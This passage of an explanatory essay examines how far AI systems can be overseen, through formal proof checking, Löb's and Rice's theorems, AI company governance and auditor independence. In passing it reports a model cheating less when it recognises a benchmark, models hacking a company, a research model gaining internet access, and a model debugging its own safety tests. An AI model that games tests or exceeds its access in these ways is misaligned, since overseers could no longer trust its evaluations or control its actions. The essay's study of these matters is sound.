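Readers can also overestimate how much a proof checker has covered. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The code for about 38 of those 290 did not even state the paper's main theorem, according to Buzzard, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

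Even when Lean checks the right theorem, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a correct proof, so the error in the written proof remained. They also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code. In one step, the paper's estimate needs four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. The theorem is still correct, but Lean's check does not cover the written argument.

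Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a more general objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims verified in Lean, but writes that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He has a point about anyone who has not run the checks, but this authority is unusual because a doubter can repeat the whole procedure.

Repeating a proof check may take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so he compiled the code on a 96-core machine that Anthropic gave him access to. An overseer who uses a proof checker can therefore still depend on the company.

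### What carries over to AI systems

A kernel could check a proof that a model is honest only if someone first wrote honesty as a formal statement, and there is no agreed way to do that.

A formal definition of honesty might require that the model never assert anything it believes to be false. Researchers would then have to define belief in terms of the billions of numbers that make up the model. Suppose they train a small program to read beliefs from the model's internal activity, and prove that the model's assertions always match the readings. The proof could be valid even if the program had learned to detect something else, such as what most people would say. The definition would also allow a model to mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Mathematicians can check a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem against a clear original, but people do not agree on exactly what honesty requires.

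Some properties of ordinary software are easier to define than honesty. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data-compression library, to Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. Developers could try to prove similar things about the software around a model, for example that it never lets the model write outside a particular folder. This would limit what a dishonest model could do without requiring a definition of honesty. The developers would still have to trust the hardware, the operating system and the people who can change the settings.

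A test with known answers needs no general definition, only cases in which the right answer is clear. The Lean Kernel Arena tests proof checkers this way. Its page on *sonanoda*, an experimental checker, reports that the checker rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. Anyone relying on the result must trust the answer key and assume that the test covers the important kinds of fault. Lean's developers added the Collatz exploit to the Arena only after they knew about it.

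Anyone who tests an AI model must assume that it behaves the same way outside the test. Unlike a proof checker, the model may recognise a test and act differently. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

Records of computing use are a check that does not depend on anything a model writes. If 10,000 chips can each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, a developer that trained a model on them for 30 days cannot have used more than about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. But an overseer has to trust whoever keeps the records and know that there are no other chips, and cannot tell from the total whether the model is honest.

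### What a system cannot prove about itself

Con-leche's proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, meaning that it does not lead to a contradiction. Similarly, as Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recount in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lean's own logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus an axiom about certain very large infinite sets is consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no proof in Lean could remove the need for an assumption of this kind.

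Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". To show that its own proofs are reliable, T would have to prove □P → P for every statement P: if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If T could prove that conditional for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

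The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. Roughly, L means "if T proves this sentence, then P".

1. If T proves L, it proves □L → P. It can also confirm that it has proved L, so it proves □L, and therefore P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Suppose that T also proves □P → P. Together with step 1, this gives □L → P.
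3. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and hence □L.
4. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

When P is 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would not be evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. A stronger system may be able to prove T consistent, but then people need a reason to trust the stronger system.

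### Trusting an equally strong successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what this means for an AI that builds its own successors. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but finds proofs faster.

The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. That guarantee has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it for a particular action only if T can already prove that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to be able to check every action itself, which defeats much of the purpose of having a successor. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

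The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose T₁ consists of T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁. But each generation has a weaker system than the last, and an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor in this way.

The obstacle arises only when trust requires proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties. Developers do something closer to this when they decide whether to trust a new model, relying mostly on tests and experience with earlier ones. Such evidence avoids Löb's theorem, but it can be wrong.

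A successor can also be more capable without using a stronger logic. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes a series of 11 proof checkers, each accepting new kinds of steps that make proofs shorter. Every level has been proved to accept only theorems that also have a Level 1 proof. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the result shows only that Level 1 proofs exist, not that those theorems are true. People who trust Level 1 for other reasons can therefore trust Level 11 as well.

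### Why no checker works for every program

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a different kind of limit. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". For any program M that prints nothing, we could write a new program that runs M and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if M finishes, so the checker could tell whether M ever finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

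The theorem does not rule out a checker that is right about many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest. It also does not apply directly to a language model choosing one token (a word or part of a word), because that is a fixed calculation that always ends. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to test one by one. The theorem applies again if an agent can write and run programs of any length.

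Developers can also design a system to make it possible to prove things about it, as the new version of zlib shows. Lean's kernel only has to check the proof that the developer supplies, not decide whether any given program is correct. An overseer could reject every program that came without a proof, but it would then reject many safe programs. If it demanded a proof of honesty, it would have to reject every language model now in use.

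## Can a company restrain a product that pays for it?

No language model has been proven honest, so someone has to decide on incomplete evidence whether each one is safe to release. For the most capable models, the people making that decision work for the company that built the model and will earn money from its release.

Anthropic described how it assesses the risks of its models in documents it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO). According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an employee group called the Frontier Red Team studies before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers. Under a separate company policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work.

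OpenAI's 2025 safety framework was similar. A group of senior staff reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, management decided, and a board committee could review the decision.

An employee who finds a danger can therefore delay a release only by convincing someone more senior. Above management is the board, and above Anthropic's board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to hold the company to its mission. Since the IPO, the lines of appointment at Anthropic have run as follows:

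| Overseer | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Management | Management |
| Chief executive | The board | The board |
| Three directors | Shareholders, with a founders' majority | Shareholders, with a founders' majority |
| Three directors | The trust | The trust |
| Seventh director | The trust, if a board committee consents | The trust, if a board committee consents |
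| Trustees | The existing trustees | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term |

### Paid in shares

AI companies usually pay their employees, including safety staff, partly in shares. Suppose a safety researcher earns $400,000 a year and holds shares worth $4 million. If a delayed release lowers the share price by 5%, the researcher loses $200,000, or half a year's salary. The prospect of that loss can affect the researcher's judgment even if nobody applies pressure.

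Shares also give their owners a reason to avoid disasters, but the incentive is too weak. Suppose a release would raise the share price by 5% but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless. On average, the shares would still gain about 4% (0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04). Someone who cared only about the shares would release the model, because harm to people outside the company wouldn't reduce the shares' value any further.

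Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and option awards, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Amodei and the other six founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. The pledge weakens their personal interest in the share price, though a founder who wants to give away a lot of money still benefits when the price is high.

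The company as a whole also needs its models to sell. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic has to keep growing fast to pay them. Google can also tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

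Still, Anthropic could afford to delay a launch for a while. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, an average of $17 billion per 90 days. The company had $131 billion on hand before the IPO and expected to net about $117 billion from the share sales. Even with no revenue for 90 days, it would be far from running out of money. Fear of losing ground to rivals is probably a bigger obstacle to a pause than these payments.

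### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' first duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, which was a strong check on paper.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave few details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

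The employees had money at stake, because they would soon be able to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. But many also trusted Altman and were angry about a decision nobody had properly explained to them, so it is hard to know how much the shares mattered.

A law firm that investigated the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, but that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The episode is therefore not a clear case of a board trying to stop a dangerous product. It still shows that a legal power to dismiss may have little effect when the staff and the main supplier can take the company's work elsewhere. A board that wanted to stop a release for safety reasons would face the same threat, although it might keep more support if it explained its reasons.

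### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It removed the cap on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can halt the release of a model.

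The Foundation has a large financial stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the stake's value at the end of 2025 and reports that the Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. A 1% fall in the stake's value would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion, some 40 times its grants for the year. Its directors could sincerely believe that a fast-growing OpenAI serves the charity best.

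Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' assessment of the first year under the agreement. If those nine approve a risky release as company directors, the Foundation can stop it only if some of them change their minds as directors of the charity.

The two directors are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director. The critics treat the timing as a sign of public relations, and they may be right, but both directors know a lot about AI safety, and Kolter leads the committee that can halt a release. Christiano's career also shows how small the pool of qualified people is. Before joining the Foundation, he had worked at OpenAI, co-authored the proposal for iterated amplification with Amodei, and been one of the first trustees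 of Anthropic's trust.

State attorneys general supervise charities and can take them to court, so OpenAI's nonprofit has an outside enforcer with legal power. Investors and the public had less information when OpenAI took a step towards its own IPO in June 2026, because it submitted the filing confidentially (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

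### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's trust has almost the opposite design, since its trustees have no money at stake and less power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as "financially disinterested". Their single share in the company lets them elect directors but entitles them to no profits. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. They choose their own successors, though they must give a board committee advance notice.

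*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Trustees who object to a planned release can advise the company and, if it ignores them, try to change the board.

The trust can replace three of the seven directors on its own. It also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control this committee (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). They also hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote that fills the other three seats. The trustees can therefore count on at most three of the seven votes against the founders, and need a fourth from a director the founders accepted.

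The trust's own power partly explains who sits on the committee. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report.

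By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule even a determined trust if the employees side with them. This resembles Hurwicz's circle of guards, except that the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, are also part of the group that can overrule it. After November 2023, it seems plausible that employees would side with a popular chief executive.

The trust had not fully used its powers before the IPO either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in early October that one of the four board seats the trust could fill was vacant. The trust and the shareholders had therefore each elected three directors, and the chief executive decided ties.

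The trustees do have one direct veto. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The veto is well placed, because "someone else will do it anyway" is the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to find convincing. But Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets that approval before it proceeds.

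Outsiders can do little if the trust agreement is broken. A shareholder who wants to enforce it must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amazon's and Google's shares, about 28% of the total, carry no ordinary votes, so 10% of the rest would cost roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' voting vehicle can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to have broken it.

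Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. People who own no shares can't bring that suit, even if a dangerous model would harm them.

Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, an astrophysicist who joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). People like these have fewer ties to the AI industry than most safety researchers do, but they depend more on Anthropic to explain the risks to them.

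### When companies have held back

AI companies sometimes give up money or time for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at finding and exploiting security flaws, when it could have sold the model to everyone. Anthropic gave up whatever other customers would have paid, though the restriction also saved scarce computing power and advertised the model's abilities. The decision was Anthropic's own, and no outsider could have forced the company to restrict access.

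This is fairly good evidence that commercial pressure does not always win, because Anthropic acted before the model had caused a public disaster. Another of its examples, the choice not to develop image and video generators, is weaker. The company presents this in its filing as a sacrifice, but the stated aim was to save computing power for research and safety. A company without such principles might have made the same choice to concentrate on its best product.

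OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026, both times by its own decision. On 18 August, four weeks after news broke that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face, it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this second pause and new controls, including a system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

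The second pause lasted 12 days. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so OpenAI lost roughly a ninth of a release cycle on its best models. That delay matters in a close race. But a company can keep selling its existing models while training is paused, so the pause probably cost OpenAI much less than withdrawing a product would have.

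The September pause followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore, so it took less restraint than pausing over a failure that a safety team had only predicted. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. If it had not paused, a state attorney general could perhaps have gone to court under the 2025 agreement, but that would have taken far longer than 12 days.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as meaning that the company will not slow down alone, and he thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. But Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". This warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they thought they were buying into an ordinary business.

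### Should safety staff leave?

Some people close to these decisions have concluded that the internal checks do not work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* from Digital Market Reports.

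The two pauses support OpenAI's reply but do not refute Robinson, because a company can stop after an accident and still have a culture that makes accidents likely. Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because outsiders rely on the reports Robinson's team wrote.

Two resignations are weak evidence of what most employees think, and contented employees rarely say so publicly. But unhappy ones may have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements once let it cancel the shares of former staff who criticised it. The company dropped those terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox exposed them, and said it had never enforced them.

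On 8 October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for leaving. Much safety work also makes models more useful and easier to sell, and respected researchers lend credibility to their employer's promises. Someone who leaves can also join an outside evaluator or a government, and no longer has a career inside the company to protect.

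The case for staying is largely that employees can see training runs, internal discussions and failures that never appear in a system card. For example, Anthropic's own manual review caught faulty training environments that no outside auditor had the access to find. If nobody inside looks for such problems, outsiders may not learn that they exist.

Departures also change who is left. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees would refuse to help with a release they thought unsafe. If half of those 200 resign, the share of employees who would refuse drops from 20% to about 11%. The company may then find it easier to replace the remaining objectors than to listen to them.

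Employees can stay at an AI company and still speak publicly about the risks of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, though he judges current models to be low-risk. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development.

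Employees risk less by signing a letter than by refusing to work. OpenAI's staff had enough power to force Altman's return in 2023, but doing so also protected the value of their shares. A threat to walk out over safety would put that value at risk, so it would be much harder to organise.

The argument for staying is therefore strongest for people who can see dangers that outsiders cannot and who would resign publicly if the company ignored a serious one. It is much weaker for someone whose work mostly makes the product better.

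### An auditor inside the company

Internal audit would let some employees report directly to the board instead of through management. Internal auditors examine how an organisation governs itself and controls its risks. The profession dates from the 1930s, and internal audit is now standard in listed companies and banks. A chief audit executive proposes a plan, the board approves it, and the auditors should then have unrestricted access to what they need.

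An internal auditor at an AI company might check whether each of the last ten releases had every required approval before launch. If management overrode a safety objection, the auditor could check who did so and whether they recorded the reason. An auditor could answer Sharma's question about the trust's veto this way even if they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

Gomez and colleagues compare this kind of governance audit with audits of the models themselves. Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly as people discover new ways to misuse it. Approval procedures change more slowly and cost less to audit. At the end of 2025, they found little evidence that anyone was providing this kind of assurance at frontier companies. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are expected to make someone responsible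 for it, but are not required to have an internal audit department.

In-house auditors are less likely to leak secrets than outside firms, but their independence is easier to doubt because the company pays them and they may own its shares. Reporting to the board does less to protect that independence when executives sit on it. At Anthropic, the chief executive is a director and the president chairs the board. An auditor there would do better to report to the safety and risk committee, whose two members in October 2026 both came from outside the company.

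Brundage and colleagues think companies "checking their own homework" cannot give outsiders enough reason to trust them, because self-checking has a poor record in other industries. Internal audit has the same problem. An auditor who finds that management bypassed a safeguard tells the board, and if the board does nothing, the public may never hear about it. Publishing everything would not solve this, since some details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside auditors with deep access, and waiting periods for people who move between the auditors and the companies.

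## Do auditor independence rules work?

Outside auditors have checked company accounts for well over a century. Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who rejects flattering accounts may lose the client to a more lenient rival.

Let G be the future income an auditor would lose by refusing to approve false accounts. Let L be what the auditor would lose if someone exposed them, and q the chance of exposure. An auditor who cared only about money would approve the accounts if

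G > q·L

An independence rule can help by lowering G or raising q or L. Before 2002, many people thought a large L was enough, because they believed a famous accounting firm would not risk its reputation for one client.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over about four years. It had kept debts and losses off its books through partnerships, some run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year.

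In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen auditor.

Andersen's partners saw at least some of the danger. In February 2001 they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he was earning from a partnership. They decided to keep Enron as a client, judging that they could manage the risks and that its fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron.

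Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2001 was about $9.3 billion, so even $100 million was only about 1% of it. If exposure would destroy the firm, approving false accounts was worth the risk for Andersen as a whole only if the chance of exposure was below about 1%. But the partner in charge of the Enron account would have lost most of his business if Enron left, while the firm's other partners would share the loss if Andersen collapsed. So a firm's reputation can do little to restrain the partner who signs the audit, even if it is worth billions.

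Andersen did collapse. Its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up its licences to audit, and the other national firms bought most of its practices, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

### The rules that followed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Its main rules on auditors each weaken a different tie:

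| Rule | What it requires | Tie it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting ban | An auditor may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, system design, internal auditing or most other consulting | Income from other work, and checking one's own work |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the account after five years | One partner's dependence on one client |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company whose top finance staff worked on its audit in the past year | The hope of a job with the client |
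| Audit committee | Independent directors, not managers, hire, pay and supervise the auditor | Management's power of appointment |
| Inspection | A new board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years | Reliance on the firms' own word |

The new board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that can fine audit firms or bar them from the market. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies, so an audit firm can't punish the board by taking its business elsewhere.

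Before 2002, the big audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, and about a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed. Deloitte had no obvious financial tie to Andersen's clients, but it had an interest in a system in which rivals reviewed each other leniently.

For ties that aren't on any list, the SEC applies its general standard that auditors must be independent in fact and in appearance. It considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and client shared or conflicting interests, makes the auditor check its own work, has the auditor act as a manager, or makes the auditor an advocate for the client. A model that helps debug its own safety tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would have trouble complying with the ban on checking one's own work.

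Other rules limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The international ethics code for accountants sets the threshold at 15% for listed companies. An auditor above the threshold for two years running must tell the client's board and arrange an outside review, and after five years must normally give up the client. Britain does not let a firm audit a listed company that is likely to regularly provide more than 10% of the firm's income.

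Neither limit would have stopped Andersen, which got about 0.6% of its revenue from Enron in 2000. Such limits matter more for small, specialised auditors. If an auditor worked only for the six AI companies in the White House agreement and they all paid the same amount, each would provide almost 17% of the auditor's income.

After all these changes, the audited company still pays its auditor. Directors, rather than managers, now choose the auditor, but they do so on the company's behalf and with its money. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change audit firms from time to time, and that Congress declined. The European Union has since introduced such a rule, usually with a limit of ten years, but the company still picks the next firm.

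### Did audits improve?

The evidence for the consulting ban is weak. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared US companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. The companies that made corrections had not paid their auditors significantly more for system design or internal auditing, two of the services that the Act bans. They had paid less for tax advice, which the Act still allows with the audit committee's approval. Perhaps an auditor who handles a client's taxes understands the business better.

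Companies that paid higher fees for a vague category of "other" services did correct their accounts more often, so the study does not rule out harm from every kind of consulting. Its data also could not include false accounts that nobody corrected. A ban can still be worth having for the sake of appearance, since few investors would trust an auditor who earned more from advice than from the audit, as Andersen did at Enron.

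Studies of partner rotation have had mixed results. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors in China made clients correct their draft accounts more often in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year. Departing partners have a reason to be careful when they know a successor will soon read their files. But in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), Gipper, Hail and Leuz used the PCAOB's data on US audits and found no sign that quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. A new partner also has to learn the client's business, which may offset some of that benefit.

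The evidence for inspection is better. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board couldn't inspect because their countries refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. The result still fits the simple model, because inspection raises q without requiring anyone to become more virtuous.

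Even so, inspectors keep finding many poor audits. In 2022 they found serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they examined, 11 percentage points more than in 2020. In all those cases, according to the PCAOB's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, auditors had given an opinion without finishing the work the standards require. The companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, and tougher inspectors would also find more faults. SEC commissioner Peirce (2024) called the rates "troublingly high" and thought they probably had several causes.

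Inspectors can also have ties to the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to examine. They got the lists through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. The staff then reviewed the files for those audits again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. The cooling-off rule in Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover KPMG's hiring of inspectors, because it applies when auditors join their clients.

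The leak also made the inspections unreliable as evidence. If a firm knows which audits the board will examine, good results on those audits reveal little about its other audits.

Regulators can also weaken their rules over time. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a quality control standard that would have required firms with more than 100 listed clients to bring in at least one outsider who could "exercise independent judgment" about their quality controls, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. Audit firms objected to the cost and difficulty of parts of the standard. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the board, under new leadership, voted unanimously in September 2026 to drop this requirement before it took effect. The board says its changes to the standard will reduce costs without compromising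 investor protection (PCAOB, 2026).

The board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In May the SEC proposed to exempt most listed companies from an outside audit of their financial controls, an Enron-era requirement that Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) calls "long reviled by corporate managers". The SEC is reviewing its independence rules too. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has denied any plan to weaken them, saying "nothing could be further from the truth" (Thomson Reuters, *SEC chief accountant Hohl dispels rumors of weakening auditor independence rules*).

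Some of these requirements may well have cost more than they were worth. But the firms that pay for them know exactly how much they cost and lobby against them, while each investor gains only a little from a better audit.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which companies lost the power to choose and pay their pollution auditors. It is probably the best evidence on the effects of that power. Nobody has run such an experiment with financial auditors.

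Since 1996, a court ruling had required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's water and air, and reported to the state's pollution control board. Existing safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required its teams to renew their certificates every two years, and let the regulator disqualify a firm for false reports.

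The system did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors could charge so little because they often skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

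- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a real audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

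Towards the end, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the plants under the old system. They found that 59% of these plants emitted more airborne particles than the law allowed, but the plants' auditors had reported that only 7% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, low enough for a plant to seem compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

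Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The new system therefore got more honest reports from existing auditors and did not work just by attracting more honest ones.

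About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks by almost half when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre behind the study, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", but the change in air pollution alone was not statistically significant.

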